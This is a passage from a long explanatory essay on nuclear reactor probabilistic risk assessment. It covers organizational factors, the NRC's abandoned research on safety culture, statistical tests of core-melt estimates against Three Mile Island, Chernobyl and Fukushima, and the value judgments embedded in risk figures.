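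The best evidence for Perrow's theory comes from the petroleum industry, where Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker found workable measures of both properties in 1999. Perrow says their results support and even extend his theory. Nuclear plants, unlike refineries and chemical plants, have too few accidents for this kind of comparison.

Hopkins makes five criticisms in *The limits of normal accident theory*: the theory covers very few accidents, its concepts are poorly defined, it is wrong in some crucial respects, attempts to extend it have replaced it, and it offers little guidance for policy. Perrow's own writing supports the first criticism. He acknowledges that Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the 1984 gas leak that killed thousands at Bhopal, India, were not true system accidents. In each, people made large, avoidable mistakes.

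The criticism about extensions is also persuasive. Sagan added the idea that managers and other groups pursue their own interests at the expense of safety, and Perrow welcomed it. But if an accident happened because managers put production first, complexity may have had little to do with it. Hopkins's complaint about policy is less fair, since Perrow did propose shutting some plants down and simplifying others. However, a government would need a reliable measure of complexity to identify those plants.

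The theory also gives no accident rate. Any accident with a frequency above zero will happen if plants run for long enough, so a practitioner can accept that core melts are inevitable and still estimate one per 20,000 reactor-years. Perrow and the practitioners disagree about whether an analyst can know that rate. That depends on how much of the danger comes from interactions missing from the event and fault trees.

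The main sociological alternative came from researchers such as Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who asked why some organizations have so few accidents with dangerous technology. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, among others, and called them high-reliability organizations. These organizations trained constantly, learned from small mistakes and made safety a goal at every level. The researchers also thought carrier crews had solved Perrow's dilemma about control. The crews followed a strict chain of command in routine work, but when the pace quickened, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem.

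Sagan tested the two theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and concluded that the high-reliability account explained them less well. Training was often ineffective, and the organizations often failed to learn from accidents. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the high-reliability findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is nonetheless more hopeful than Perrow that better engineering and organization can prevent system accidents. Hopkins, in *Issues in safety science*, later found problems with both theories.

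Both camps also chose their cases in a way that weakens their conclusions. Perrow complained that investigators blame whatever conditions they find after an accident without checking whether other plants had the same conditions and no accident. His own case studies have this weakness. Studies of successful organizations have the reverse problem, since organizations that failed may also have trained hard and talked constantly about safety.

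If the high-reliability researchers are even partly right, well-run plants have lower failure rates than badly run ones. Analysts could then try to measure the quality of management and include it in a PRA.

### One weakness, many failures

Ghosh and Apostolakis, in *Organizational Contributions to Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (2005), describe how a single weakness can disable several machines. At one plant in 1999, all four emergency diesel generators were briefly out of service while the reactor ran at full power, because each had the same switch in the wrong position. An ordinary common-cause factor can cover this, since the generators are alike. In another case, one organizational failing, poor prioritization, led to the main failures in both a start-up boiler and a steam valve. PRAs do not usually include a common cause for such different machines.

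Practitioners can reply that their failure rates come from real plants, including badly managed ones, so the effects of bad management are already in the data. This is largely true of each rate taken alone, but not of combinations of failures. Suppose every part fails 10 times in 1,000 on average across the industry. At nine plants out of ten the rate is 5 in 1,000, and at the tenth, where maintenance is poor, it is 55.

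| Different parts that must all fail | Calculated from the average rate | Average of the ten plants | Underestimated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,100 | 3 times |
| Three | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 60,000 | 17 times |
| Four | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1.1 million | 92 times |

These numbers are invented, but in general, the more backups a plant has, the more its estimated safety depends on the assumption that nothing affects them all. Nearly all the danger in the example comes from the one badly run plant, and an assessment using average rates cannot identify it.

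### The work-process method

George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer at MIT who later became an NRC commissioner, made one of the most detailed attempts to correct for this. *The work process analysis model (WPAM)* (Davoudian, Wu and Apostolakis, 1994) starts from the fact that plant staff do most jobs in a standard sequence of steps. A repair, for example, begins with a request. Staff then decide how urgent the repair is, plan and schedule it, carry it out, return the equipment to its normal state and document the work. Most steps include a check, such as a review of the plan or a test after the repair.

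The analysis then proceeds as follows:

1. The analysts draw each work process with its checks, and decide which organizational factors, such as communication or technical knowledge, affect each step. Experts give each factor a weight.
2. They rate the plant on these factors, using surveys, interviews and observation.
3. They take the minimal cut sets from the plant's existing PRA. A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of failures that is enough to damage the core.
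4. They label each failure in a cut set by its work process, the type of failure, the department responsible and the equipment involved.
5. They use the labels to judge how closely the failures are linked. Two human errors of the same type get a correlation of 1, two human errors of different types 0.5, and a human error and an equipment fault 0.1. Two equipment faults of different types get 0.01.
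6. They recalculate the cut set, replacing the independent probability of each later failure with its probability given the earlier ones.

For a cut set with two failures, the last step is

frequency = f × P(first failure) × P(second failure | first failure)

where f is the frequency of the initiating event. Suppose a small pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the core melts if a worker has left a valve shut and a technician has also set a gauge wrongly, each of which happens 1 time in 100. If the errors are independent, this accident happens once in 10 million reactor-years. If a plant where one worker has made the first error has a 1 in 10 chance of the other, the frequency rises to one in a million.

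In a preliminary case study, WPAM doubled the estimate of a plant's core damage frequency. That increase just reaches the Lewis Committee's threshold for a significant omission, but it falls within even the Reactor Safety Study's error band. WPAM's correlations are also round numbers chosen by judgment, much like THERP's levels of dependence between operators, so the doubling shows that the organization's effect could matter but not how large it is.

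### System, action, management

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineer at Stanford University, and Dean Murphy worked in the opposite direction. Their method, SAM, begins with the equipment and works up to the managers. Murphy and Paté-Cornell (1996), in *The SAM Framework*, first build an ordinary PRA of the physical system. They then add the decisions and actions that change its probabilities, and finally the management factors, such as incentives, training and hiring, that influence those actions. In symbols,

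P(accident | management) = Σ P(accident | action) × P(action | management)

with the sum taken over everything the workers might do.

The National Academies' *Appendix B Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* applies the method to a ship that loses power and runs aground. Maintenance affects the chance of losing power, and the crew's skill affects the chance of controlling the drifting ship. Management affects maintenance through budgets and schedules, and crew skill through hiring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tight budget raises the share of ships with poor maintenance from 10 to 40 percent. If poorly maintained ships lose power on 3 voyages in 1,000 and other ships on 1 in 1,000, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.8 per 1,000 voyages. If the same budget also leads to less skilled crews, who fail to save a drifting ship 1 time in 5 instead of 1 in 10, groundings triple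 from 0.12 to 0.36 per 1,000 voyages.

Murphy and Paté-Cornell offer four models for estimating what workers will do. Three describe how people form an intention, whether by weighing all the options rationally, settling for one that seems good enough, or following a rule. The fourth covers whether they carry out the intention correctly. A manager can use the analysis to compare, for instance, a change in bonuses with a new piece of equipment.

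SAM also does not use the common rule that a fixed share of accidents, often 80 percent, is due to human error. The National Academies appendix rejects this rule because an investigator who traces any failure back far enough will reach a human decision. Even when a wave topples an oil platform, the failure can count as an error by the engineer who decided how strong to make the platform.

The methods differ mainly in where management enters the calculation and in the evidence they need. The table includes two simpler methods. The omega factor splits a component's failure rate into an inherent part and a part due to the organization. Sweden's nuclear regulator sponsored a method that uses a plant's record to rate its safety culture, meaning the priority its people give to safety, and then adjusts failure rates to match that rating.

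| Method | What management changes | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Omega factor | The failure rate of each component | Event reports detailed enough to show which failures had organizational causes |
| WPAM | The links between failures in a cut set | Surveys and interviews at the plant; experts' weights and correlations |
| SAM | The probability of each human action | The chance of each action under each management policy, mostly from expert opinion |
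| Swedish method | Failure rates throughout the plant | Five indicators, such as yearly maintenance problems, chosen by experts from a list of 78 |

The best data for the omega factor came from ten years of reports on one type of safety pump. Organizational weaknesses, such as poor procedures or training, accounted for 75 percent of the events. This figure has the same problem as the 80 percent rule, since it depends on how far back the analyst looks for a cause. Paté-Cornell and Murphy (1996), in *Human and management factors in probabilistic risk analysis*, applied SAM to the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, the space shuttle's heat shield and the risks of anesthesia. They describe the links between management and failure in these studies as "coarsely quantified".

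### Why the NRC gave up

The NRC spent more than a decade looking for better evidence. Researchers at Pacific Northwest Laboratory began in the early 1980s with public records of how each power company was organized. Their results were hard to interpret. J. N. Sorensen reports in the NRC's *Safety Culture* (2002) that plants with more layers of management had more equipment failures but complied better with regulations. Plants whose operators scored well on exams did not report fewer personnel errors.

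At Brookhaven National Laboratory, Haber, O'Brien and colleagues studied how people at a plant actually worked together (*Influence of Organizational Factors on Performance Reliability*, 1991). Later work at Brookhaven produced a list of 20 organizational factors. But the team collected data at only two nuclear plants and one fossil-fuel plant. It chose the nuclear plants because both had excellent safety records, so the data cannot show whether bad management leads to more failures.

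Studies of the chemical industry had been more successful. At ten plants owned by one company, nine out of ten measures of workers' attitudes to safety tracked the accident rates that workers reported. At Sellafield, a British plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel, 16 of 19 measures did. These studies had enough accidents to compare, but the accidents were mostly injuries to individual workers. Good attitudes might prevent falls and burns without preventing a rare combination of failures in a reactor. Workers reported both their attitudes and their accidents, so a recent injury could easily lower a worker's opinion of the company.

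Nuclear researchers had to use measures such as unplanned shutdowns and reports of minor events in place of serious accidents. Sorensen concluded that statistical evidence clearly linking safety culture to safe operation was surprisingly rare, especially in the nuclear industry. Organizations also change faster than equipment does. Ghosh and Apostolakis note that people become vigilant after an accident and then gradually relax, so a model that fits a plant this year may not fit it a few years later.

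Weak evidence was only part of the reason. *Social Scientists in an Adversarial Environment* (Wellock, 2021) shows that the NRC had long believed it should regulate plants but leave management to their owners, who might otherwise stop feeling responsible for safety. After Three Mile Island and later mishaps, it began to judge management and hoped social scientists would give it an objective way to do so. The companies resisted, and the NRC dropped the research in the mid-1990s. *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (Little, 2022), a summary of Wellock's history, adds that the assessments were expensive and that plant owners considered them intrusive. One NRC psychologist recalled that her engineering colleagues called her field "fluffy".

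Little argues that the NRC set the wrong test, because interviews and close observation can reveal a badly run plant even if nobody can turn the result into a failure rate. He is right that a judgment can be useful without fitting into a PRA. But a regulator needs evidence it can defend when a company disputes it, and the NRC had already had trouble with this. In 1980 it began grading plants' performance under the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance. Companies criticized the program throughout its existence as lacking objectivity, and the NRC eventually discontinued it.

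### Inspection instead of a number

In June 1998, the NRC's commissioners ordered staff to stop spending money on a systematic method of inferring how well managers performed (Hoyle 1998, *Staff Requirements*). Staff could still draw conclusions about management from inspections and from investigations of events, but could not use managers' competence as an input when developing early-warning indicators. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1998) shows that all the commissioners agreed.

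A year later they approved a trial of the Reactor Oversight Process, which relies on inspections and numerical performance indicators. For reactor safety, the indicators cover initiating events, the systems that respond to them, the barriers that contain radioactivity, and emergency planning. The NRC's staff also named three matters that affect all four areas: human performance, workers' freedom to raise safety concerns, and how well a plant finds and fixes its problems. When Sorensen wrote, none of the three had an indicator. The NRC was therefore measuring management only through its results, which may look good for years while a hidden weakness grows.

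Canada's regulator went further and assessed plants directly on 19 of the 20 factors on the Brookhaven list, without needing to convert the answers into a core damage frequency. The IAEA also sends teams to review the safety culture of plants that ask for it.

The NRC moved partway in this direction after inspectors found severe corrosion in the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in 2002. According to Wellock, it added qualitative findings from its abandoned research to the oversight process, which became stable only once it gave experts on safety culture a role. In 2011 the NRC published a Safety Culture Policy Statement, which sets out what it expects of companies but lacks the force of a regulation.

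Researchers have continued to work on models. *On the Theoretical Foundations and Principles of Organizational Safety Risk Analysis*, a study sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration, combines fault trees with simulations of how an organization changes over time. The simulations address the complaint that organizations change, but they require even more data about the organization. In 2005 Ghosh and Apostolakis found no consensus on how to put organizations into a PRA, or on whether anyone could do it successfully, and regulators around the world were handling safety culture separately from PRA.

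More recently, critics have turned to the regulator's culture. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) praises the NRC for repeatedly stepping in to restore a healthy safety culture at plants, but says that too many of the agency's employees fear reprisals. In June 2025 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an American research group, held a workshop on the NRC's internal culture with former commissioners, senior leaders and staff. Lutz and Cole published the workshop's findings that October in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (2025).

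## Do the accidents that have happened refute the estimates?

Reactors have now run long enough for a rough check on the predicted accident frequency, which can be compared with the number of accidents divided by reactor-years of operation. By March 2011 the world's power reactors had operated for about 14,500 reactor-years, and three accidents had melted a large part of a core: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three cores melted.

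The Reactor Safety Study put the frequency of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. If that figure held for every reactor in the world, the expected number of core melts in 14,500 reactor-years would be 14,500 ÷ 20,000 = 0.725. If core melts are also independent and equally likely in every reactor-year, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly n of them:

P(n) = e^(−m) × mⁿ / n!

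Here m, the expected number of core melts, is 0.725. The chance of no core melt is 48 percent, of one 35 percent, of two 13 percent, and of three or more about 4 percent. The result is much worse for the study if each melted core counts as a separate event.

| What counts as an event | Number | Observed frequency per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
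| An accident | 3 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 27 |
| A melted core | 5 | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 1,100 |

Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counts the three Fukushima cores separately because each reactor also adds its own operating years to the total. That is the right way to find an average rate. But the Poisson formula requires independent events, and one tsunami knocked out the power supply of all three reactors. Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, adds that fallout from the first explosion hampered work on the neighboring units. The three meltdowns were therefore not independent, so 1 in 27 is the fairer measure of how surprising the record is.

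Three accidents weigh against the 1975 Rasmussen study's estimate but do not rule it out. Kaiser (2012), one of several analysts whose figures the NRC has compiled, also counted three and gave a 95 percent confidence range of 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 1,600. The 1975 estimate falls just inside that range. Rasmussen's team had set an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, which implies about four core melts over the same period.

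The result also depends on the date of the count. People tend to do this calculation just after an accident, when the observed rate is highest. By 2025 the world's reactors had added roughly 5,500 reactor-years without another core melt, for a total of about 20,000. Over that total, the study's estimate implies one core melt on average, and the chance of three or more rises to 8 percent.

### Near misses as fractions of an accident

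Three accidents are too few to give a precise rate. The Lewis Committee had recommended studying precursors, which are events that could have led to a severe accident if more had gone wrong, and in 1979 the NRC began a program to study them. In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) screened about 19,400 reports of events at American plants from 1969 to 1979. They examined 529 in detail and kept 169 as precursors. For each precursor, they drew an event tree that started with the failures that had occurred, and calculated the chance that the remaining safety systems would have failed too.

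This method counts an actual accident as 1 and a near miss as its chance of ending in core damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 reactor-years included one accident, one fire with a 0.3 chance of ending in core damage, and 100 minor events with a 1 in 1,000 chance each. The total is 1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.4 accidents, or one per roughly 290 reactor-years.

Minarick and Kukielka's actual total was 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, or one every 220 to 590 reactor-years. This was 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure for core melts, which are somewhat worse accidents. Both analysts worked for Science Applications, the firm that had earlier told EPRI that the study's figure was most likely 12 times too high.

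Three Mile Island accounted for about half of the new estimate. The other major contributors were the Browns Ferry fire and a 1978 loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California. William Cottrell, who directed the center that did the work, doubted that anyone could say whether an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected once every 4 years or once every 100. He suggested that the estimate might be too low by a factor of 2 or 3, or too high by a factor of 10 or even 100.

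The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after Three Mile Island, replied in September 1982 that the estimate was 30 times too high. According to *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue 1983), the institute thought that the event trees did not match the plants' real equipment, that some of the chosen failures were irrelevant, and that the analysts had given operators too little credit for improvising. It also gave the industry credit for repairs made since the accidents, and it counted reactor-years up to 1982 but no precursors from the later years.

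The last step is clearly unfair because it increases the denominator without changing the numerator. The factor of 30 can't apply to the 1970s either. Dividing the estimate by 30 gives one accident in 6,700 to 18,000 reactor-years, but Three Mile Island, which accounted for half of the total, alone contributed at least one in 1,200. The institute's figure makes sense only as a forecast for plants whose owners had fixed the known problems.

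Robert Minogue, the NRC's research director, made a similar argument. After the reviews, the contractors lowered their estimate only slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. The PRAs published by then averaged about 0.3 per 1,000, which was already six times the Reactor Safety Study's figure. Minogue judged the two results consistent if he left out Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, assuming the repairs had worked. A preliminary estimate for 1980 and 1981 was about 0.25 per 1,000, and he cautiously suggested that this might indicate a downward trend.

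Many of the precursor study's failure rates for individual systems were within a factor of 10 of the Reactor Safety Study's. Minogue thought the larger gap in the totals came mainly from common-cause failures and subtle interactions that PRAs could not yet model. This supports the critics who said analysts could estimate how often parts fail but not how often they fail together.

### Counting again after Fukushima

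M. V. Ramana returned to the comparison five weeks after the tsunami in *Fukushima* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2011). He argued that severe accidents had happened much more often than risk models predicted, and that the models accounted poorly for single events that disable several safety systems. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, published his own count the same year. *How safe is nuclear power?* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) analyzed past core melts using lists from the Guardian and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, because the IAEA has no public list of nuclear accidents.

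| Count | Events | Reactor-years | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran, 2011 | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Raju, Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Raju, Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Cochran, 2012, without doubtful events | 6 | 15,400 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Rose and Sweeting | not given | not given | 1 in 3,700 |
| Kaiser, 2012 | 3 | not given | 1 in 5,000 |

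Most of the spread comes from differences over which accidents to count. Cochran's longest list includes the Sodium Reactor Experiment, a small test reactor in California. Raju leaves out experimental reactors but includes a 1969 accident at Saint-Laurent in France that melted 50 kilograms of fuel. That accident was much smaller than the core melt Rasmussen's team considered, so the higher frequencies in the table are not a direct test of their estimate.

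Downer and Ramana write that catastrophic accidents have been more frequent "by orders-of-magnitude" than official assessments predicted. The observed frequency is only about 4 to 7 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate. It is hundreds or thousands of times higher than the estimates for newer designs, but the reactors that melted were not of those designs.

Raju makes this second comparison. He tests claims of about 1 in 2 million for the AP1000, 1 in 1.4 million for the French company Areva's EPR, and 1 in 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam in India. He begins by treating every possible accident rate as equally likely, and then uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, to update those beliefs with the accident record. The probability that the true rate is as low as λ or lower is then approximately

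(λT)^(n+1) / (n+1)!

where T is the total of reactor-years and n the number of accidents. For the AP1000, with Fukushima as one accident, λT is 0.0078 and n is 6. The answer is 3 in 10 billion billion.

This calculation assumes that old and new reactors share one unchanging rate. Raju repeats it with a rate that falls steadily as the industry gains experience, and the probability rises to about one in a trillion. But he limits the total improvement to a factor of 50, while Westinghouse claims a rate nearly 800 times lower than the average he observed. The limit almost rules out the company's claim before the calculation counts any accidents. Raju says that readers can choose a different limit, and a believer in the AP1000 would choose a higher one, since its new cooling system is supposed to be a break with earlier designs rather than a gradual improvement.

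When there are few accidents, the result also depends on the starting assumption. The United States had one core melt, at Three Mile Island, in 3,839 reactor-years. Raju's formula, worked out exactly, gives a probability of less than 2 percent that the American rate is 1 in 20,000 reactor-years or lower. A different starting assumption, which gives more weight to low rates and matches the NRC's published range for the same record, raises that probability to 17 percent.

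### Accidents measured in dollars

Few core melts have occurred, so Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 nuclear accidents of all sizes and ranked them by cost. The costs included property damage, cleanup, evacuation and lost output, plus $6 million for each death. The rate of accidents costing at least $20 million fell from the 1970s on, then leveled off after Chernobyl at 2 or 3 a year for every 1,000 reactors.

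The typical accident also became cheaper after about 1980, but the worst ones did not. Among the later accidents, raising the cost threshold tenfold reduced the number of accidents above it by a factor of only about 3.5. Fukushima alone caused nearly 60 percent of the total damage since 1946. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), an earlier comparison, found that the curve from the Reactor Safety Study falls off much faster than this. If so, the Reactor Safety Study was more seriously wrong about how bad accidents can get than about how often cores melt.

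Wheatley and colleagues calculated a 50 percent chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. In the final version of the study, which covered 216 events, the period was 60 to 150 years, according to an abstract posted by the Rising Powers Initiative. For the 388 reactors then running, that range implies one such accident in roughly 34,000 to 84,000 reactor-years. These forecasts depend heavily on Fukushima, because no other accident cost nearly as much. The data also include accidents at mines, fuel factories and other sites without a power reactor, which makes them a poor guide to core damage frequency.

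### Are old reactors a fair test of present ones?

The best answer from practitioners came from George Apostolakis, by then an NRC commissioner. In *Beware of the Assumptions* (2014), he points out that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors, past and present, as interchangeable. He gives the example of the four American presidents assassinated in 211 years, a rate of 1.9 percent a year, or 48 times a firefighter's risk of death, but nobody thinks a modern president faces that risk. In another example, an astronaut is about to fly after five similar missions, one of which failed. The astronaut should worry more if the fifth mission failed than if the first did, although the failure rate is 1 in 5 either way.

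Reactors differ in design, site and regulation, and their owners modify them after every major accident. After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened its requirements for backup water supplies, relief valves and operator training. After Fukushima, it required plants to prepare for accidents at several reactors at once and for natural disasters more severe than those they were designed to withstand. In PRAs of 61 American reactors, mostly done after 2005, the average estimate is one core damage accident in about 21,000 reactor-years. Apostolakis thinks these estimates describe today's plants, while the historical rate describes plants that no longer exist in the same form.

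Pooling different reactor designs matters most for Chernobyl, whose Soviet design the Reactor Safety Study never covered. If Chernobyl is excluded, the chance of two or more accidents at the study's estimated rate is about 1 in 6, or a little less if the reactor-years of similar Soviet plants are also excluded. On the American record alone, the chance of at least one core melt is also about 1 in 6. Neither result is surprising enough to discredit the study. Fukushima is harder to exclude than Chernobyl, because its reactors were of an American design and one of the two plants in the study had a boiling water reactor of the same family.

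The evidence that reactors have become steadily safer is mixed. The fall in costly accidents after Chernobyl was not statistically significant, and Rose and Sweeting found little or no learning, depending on which list of accidents they used. Repairs made after an accident protect best against a repeat of that accident. Fukushima did not resemble Three Mile Island, and the improvements made in the 32 years between them did not prevent it.

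Apostolakis's argument also weakens the industry's frequent claim that years without accidents show reactors are safe, since those years would be equally weak evidence about present reactors if old accidents are. Raju notes that Indian officials had called their record impeccable after a few hundred reactor-years. He puts India's total at 394. Even if core melts occurred at a rate of 1 per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of having none in that time would have been 67 percent.

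The NRC considers worldwide accident rates too coarse for decisions about a particular plant, but concedes that analysts should re-examine their models when PRA results differ greatly from those rates.

### The tsunami at Fukushima

The earthquake of March 11, 2011 cut off Fukushima Daiichi's outside electricity, and the three reactors that were running shut down. The plant then depended on its backup diesel generators until the tsunami flooded the basements where they stood. Twelve of the site's 13 generators failed.

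Raju uses the 13 generators to show how a PRA can go wrong. If each generator fails 1 time in 10 and the failures are independent, the chance of losing exactly 12 of the 13 is about one in 100 billion. A practitioner would object that analysts stopped calculating it this way decades earlier. With a beta factor of 0.1, which assumes that a tenth of each generator's failures disable all the others too, the chance of losing them all is about 1 in 100. But a beta factor comes from records of ordinary equipment failures, such as faulty parts and bad maintenance, so analysts can't use it to estimate how often the sea will come over the wall.

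The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for waves of about 6 meters, based on models of past earthquakes rather than on a probability. Official investigations later found that TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a larger earthquake, of a kind a government panel thought possible, could send water 15.7 meters high onto the site. The company asked for more study and had built no new defenses when a wave 14 to 15 meters high hit the plant.

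Japan had used PRA for about 30 years before the Fukushima accident, though less than the United States. According to *Structural Ignorance of Expertise in Nuclear Safety Controversies* (2021), engineers had used it to design new reactors and to plan for severe accidents after Chernobyl, but regulators had not rebuilt their rules around it. Japan's government told the IAEA after the accident that the industry and its regulators had not always used PRA effectively. Specialists quoted by Wheatley and colleagues argue that many PRAs cover only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant, so an accident caused by a flood cannot refute them.

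That defense is logically sound, but it makes the totals much less useful. If an assessment leaves out tsunamis, its total covers only the risk from other causes, and a reader who sees just "one in a million" will not know that.

Much of the blame for Fukushima lies in not applying the method. An analyst who asked what could disable every generator at once should have thought of flooding, which the Lewis Committee had named as a common cause in 1978. If a wave high enough to flood the generators came once in 10,000 years and usually led to a core melt, such waves alone would cause core melts about twice as often as the Reactor Safety Study estimated for all causes combined. Moving some generators uphill or putting them behind watertight doors would have been worthwhile even if the estimate of the wave's frequency was off by a factor of several.

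But even a PRA that included tsunamis would not have given a reliable estimate of total risk. Very large tsunamis are so rare that written records include few of them, and experts could easily differ by a factor of 10 or 100 about how often to expect one. The NRC says methods for assessing tsunami risk are still less mature than those for faults inside the plant.

*Fukushima, risk, and probability* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2011) proposes adding "possibilistic" thinking, a term from the sociologist Lee Clarke, in which planners consider the worst that could happen as well as how likely it is. TEPCO's 2008 calculation came close to this, giving the height of a possible tsunami without a probability, but the company did not act on it. TEPCO might have found it harder to delay if a credible estimate had shown that such waves were not especially rare.

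*Structural Ignorance* warns against treating PRA as the solution. Japan's new regulator required plant owners to carry out PRAs, but used the results mainly as "toppings" on its fixed engineering rules. The paper argues that PRA helps only if regulators let the results challenge those rules.

### Estimates of one in a million

Operating experience cannot confirm an estimate this low. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a type of reactor has a core melt less than once per million reactor-years would take about 3 million reactor-years without one. A fleet of 400 reactors would need 7,500 years to accumulate that much experience.

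However, a single accident can be strong evidence against an estimate if it happens to the kind of reactor the estimate covers. Raju cites a 1966 estimate by General Electric that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance per year of a catastrophic failure. The company assumed that three systems would all have to fail, and that each failed once in 100 years. By 2011, boiling water reactors with the company's two older types of containment had run for about 1,900 reactor-years. If the estimate had been right, the chance of even one accident like Fukushima in that time would have been about 1 in 500.

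Failures can also refute an estimate quickly when many copies of the same machine are in use. Boeing estimated that a lithium-ion battery on its 787 airliner would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000. Both failures involved the design Boeing had assessed, so nobody could attribute them to an older one.

The newest reactors have no such record, so Raju uses their makers' behavior as evidence instead. Indian law capped compensation for an accident at about 25 billion rupees and let the plant operator recover some of it from a supplier of faulty equipment. At the accident rate claimed for Kudankulam, the expected cost of paying the full amount would be only 2,500 rupees per reactor-year, yet foreign suppliers refused to accept the liability. Raju concludes that they do not believe their own numbers. He acknowledges that they may also have feared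 a future government would ignore the cap, but if accidents were as rare as they claimed, even that should not have made insurance very expensive.

The accident record of older reactors can still help estimate one input to the formula of Ord and colleagues, the accident rate for a reactor whose assessment is badly wrong. The earlier example assumed 1 in 1,000. The worldwide record suggests about 1 in 4,800, although a modern reactor with a flawed assessment might still be safer than that. If the rate is 1 in 4,800, the AP1000's claimed rate of 1 in 2.4 million becomes about 1 in 400,000 with a 1 in 100 chance of a serious flaw, and about 1 in 47,000 with a 1 in 10 chance.

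## Which value judgments does a risk number contain?

Two groups can agree on how often reactor cores will melt and how many people will die, and still disagree about whether to build reactors. Kristin Shrader-Frechette's *Risk and Rationality* (1991) gives the example of two studies of nuclear power, one by the Ford Foundation and the Mitre Corporation and the other by the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS). Both used the same estimates of accident probability and consequences, but Ford-Mitre favored nuclear power and UCS opposed it. The Ford-Mitre analysts chose the option with the best average result, whereas UCS wanted to avoid the worst possible one. UCS had also disputed the Reactor Safety Study's probabilities, so this preference was only part of its case.

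Shrader-Frechette, a philosopher then at the University of South Florida, argues that analysts make value judgments throughout an assessment. They decide which harms to count, how to add them up, what to compare them with, and which mistakes to risk when evidence is limited. She does not think this makes the estimates worthless, and she wants governments to keep quantifying risks but decide democratically which ones are acceptable.

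### Which harms count, and for how much?

An assessment can list early deaths, later cancers and ruined farmland separately. To combine them into one figure, someone has to decide how much each counts. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that advises the NRC, did this openly in 1980. It proposed spending up to $5 million to prevent an early death but only $1 million to prevent a cancer death years after an accident, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). One argument for the difference is that early deaths usually cost more years of life. Someone who thinks all deaths count equally would reject that argument, and no data about reactors could resolve the disagreement.

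Other proposals put a dollar value on preventing radiation exposure instead. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, suggested spending $100 to prevent each person-rem, a unit of the total radiation dose to a population, and said this was equivalent to $1 million per life saved. In 1983 the NRC adopted $1,000 per person-rem for a trial period, which by the same conversion comes to $10 million per life. Other regulators' figures varied even more. Shrader-Frechette reports that American safety rules implied spending $30,000 to save a car passenger and $5 million to save a steelworker.

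An analyst who reports only the average risk also makes an unstated judgment about fairness, by treating differences between people as unimportant. People can differ more than 200-fold in their sensitivity to toxic substances, so two people assigned the same average risk may face very different dangers.

Leaving a harm out of a risk number gives it a weight of zero. The NRC's advisers discussed the loss of good farmland or an important underground water supply, but could not justify a particular limit and proposed none.

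### One large accident or many small ones?

Multiplying deaths by their probability treats one accident that kills 1,000 people as equal to 1,000 accidents that kill one each. Anyone who considers the single large accident worse can give it extra weight by raising the number of deaths to a power:

weighted harm = frequency × (deaths)^α

If α is 1, every death counts the same. The NRC's advisers proposed 1.2 for early deaths, and several writers cited by Shrader-Frechette proposed 2. Suppose Plant A has an accident that kills 10 people once in 5,000 years, and Plant B has one that kills 1,000 people once in a million years.

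| α | Plant A, weighted deaths per 1,000 years | Plant B, weighted deaths per 1,000 years | More dangerous plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 | B |
| 2 | 20 | 1,000 | B |

The ranking of the two plants reverses when α passes 1.15, although nothing about either plant has changed. The advisers called their α of 1.2 a small element of risk aversion, but it is enough to cause this reversal. At $5 million per weighted death, it would also justify spending about $20 billion to prevent one accident that kills 1,000 people, compared with $5 billion to prevent 1,000 accidents that kill one person each.

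Shrader-Frechette defends the extra weight by arguing that a massive accident disrupts society more than the same number of scattered deaths. But a regulator who sets α at 1.2 would choose Plant A and accept one more actual death every 1,000 years. Instead of raising α, analysts could estimate the disruption and list it as a separate harm, so that readers could weigh it against the additional deaths.

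### Compared with what?

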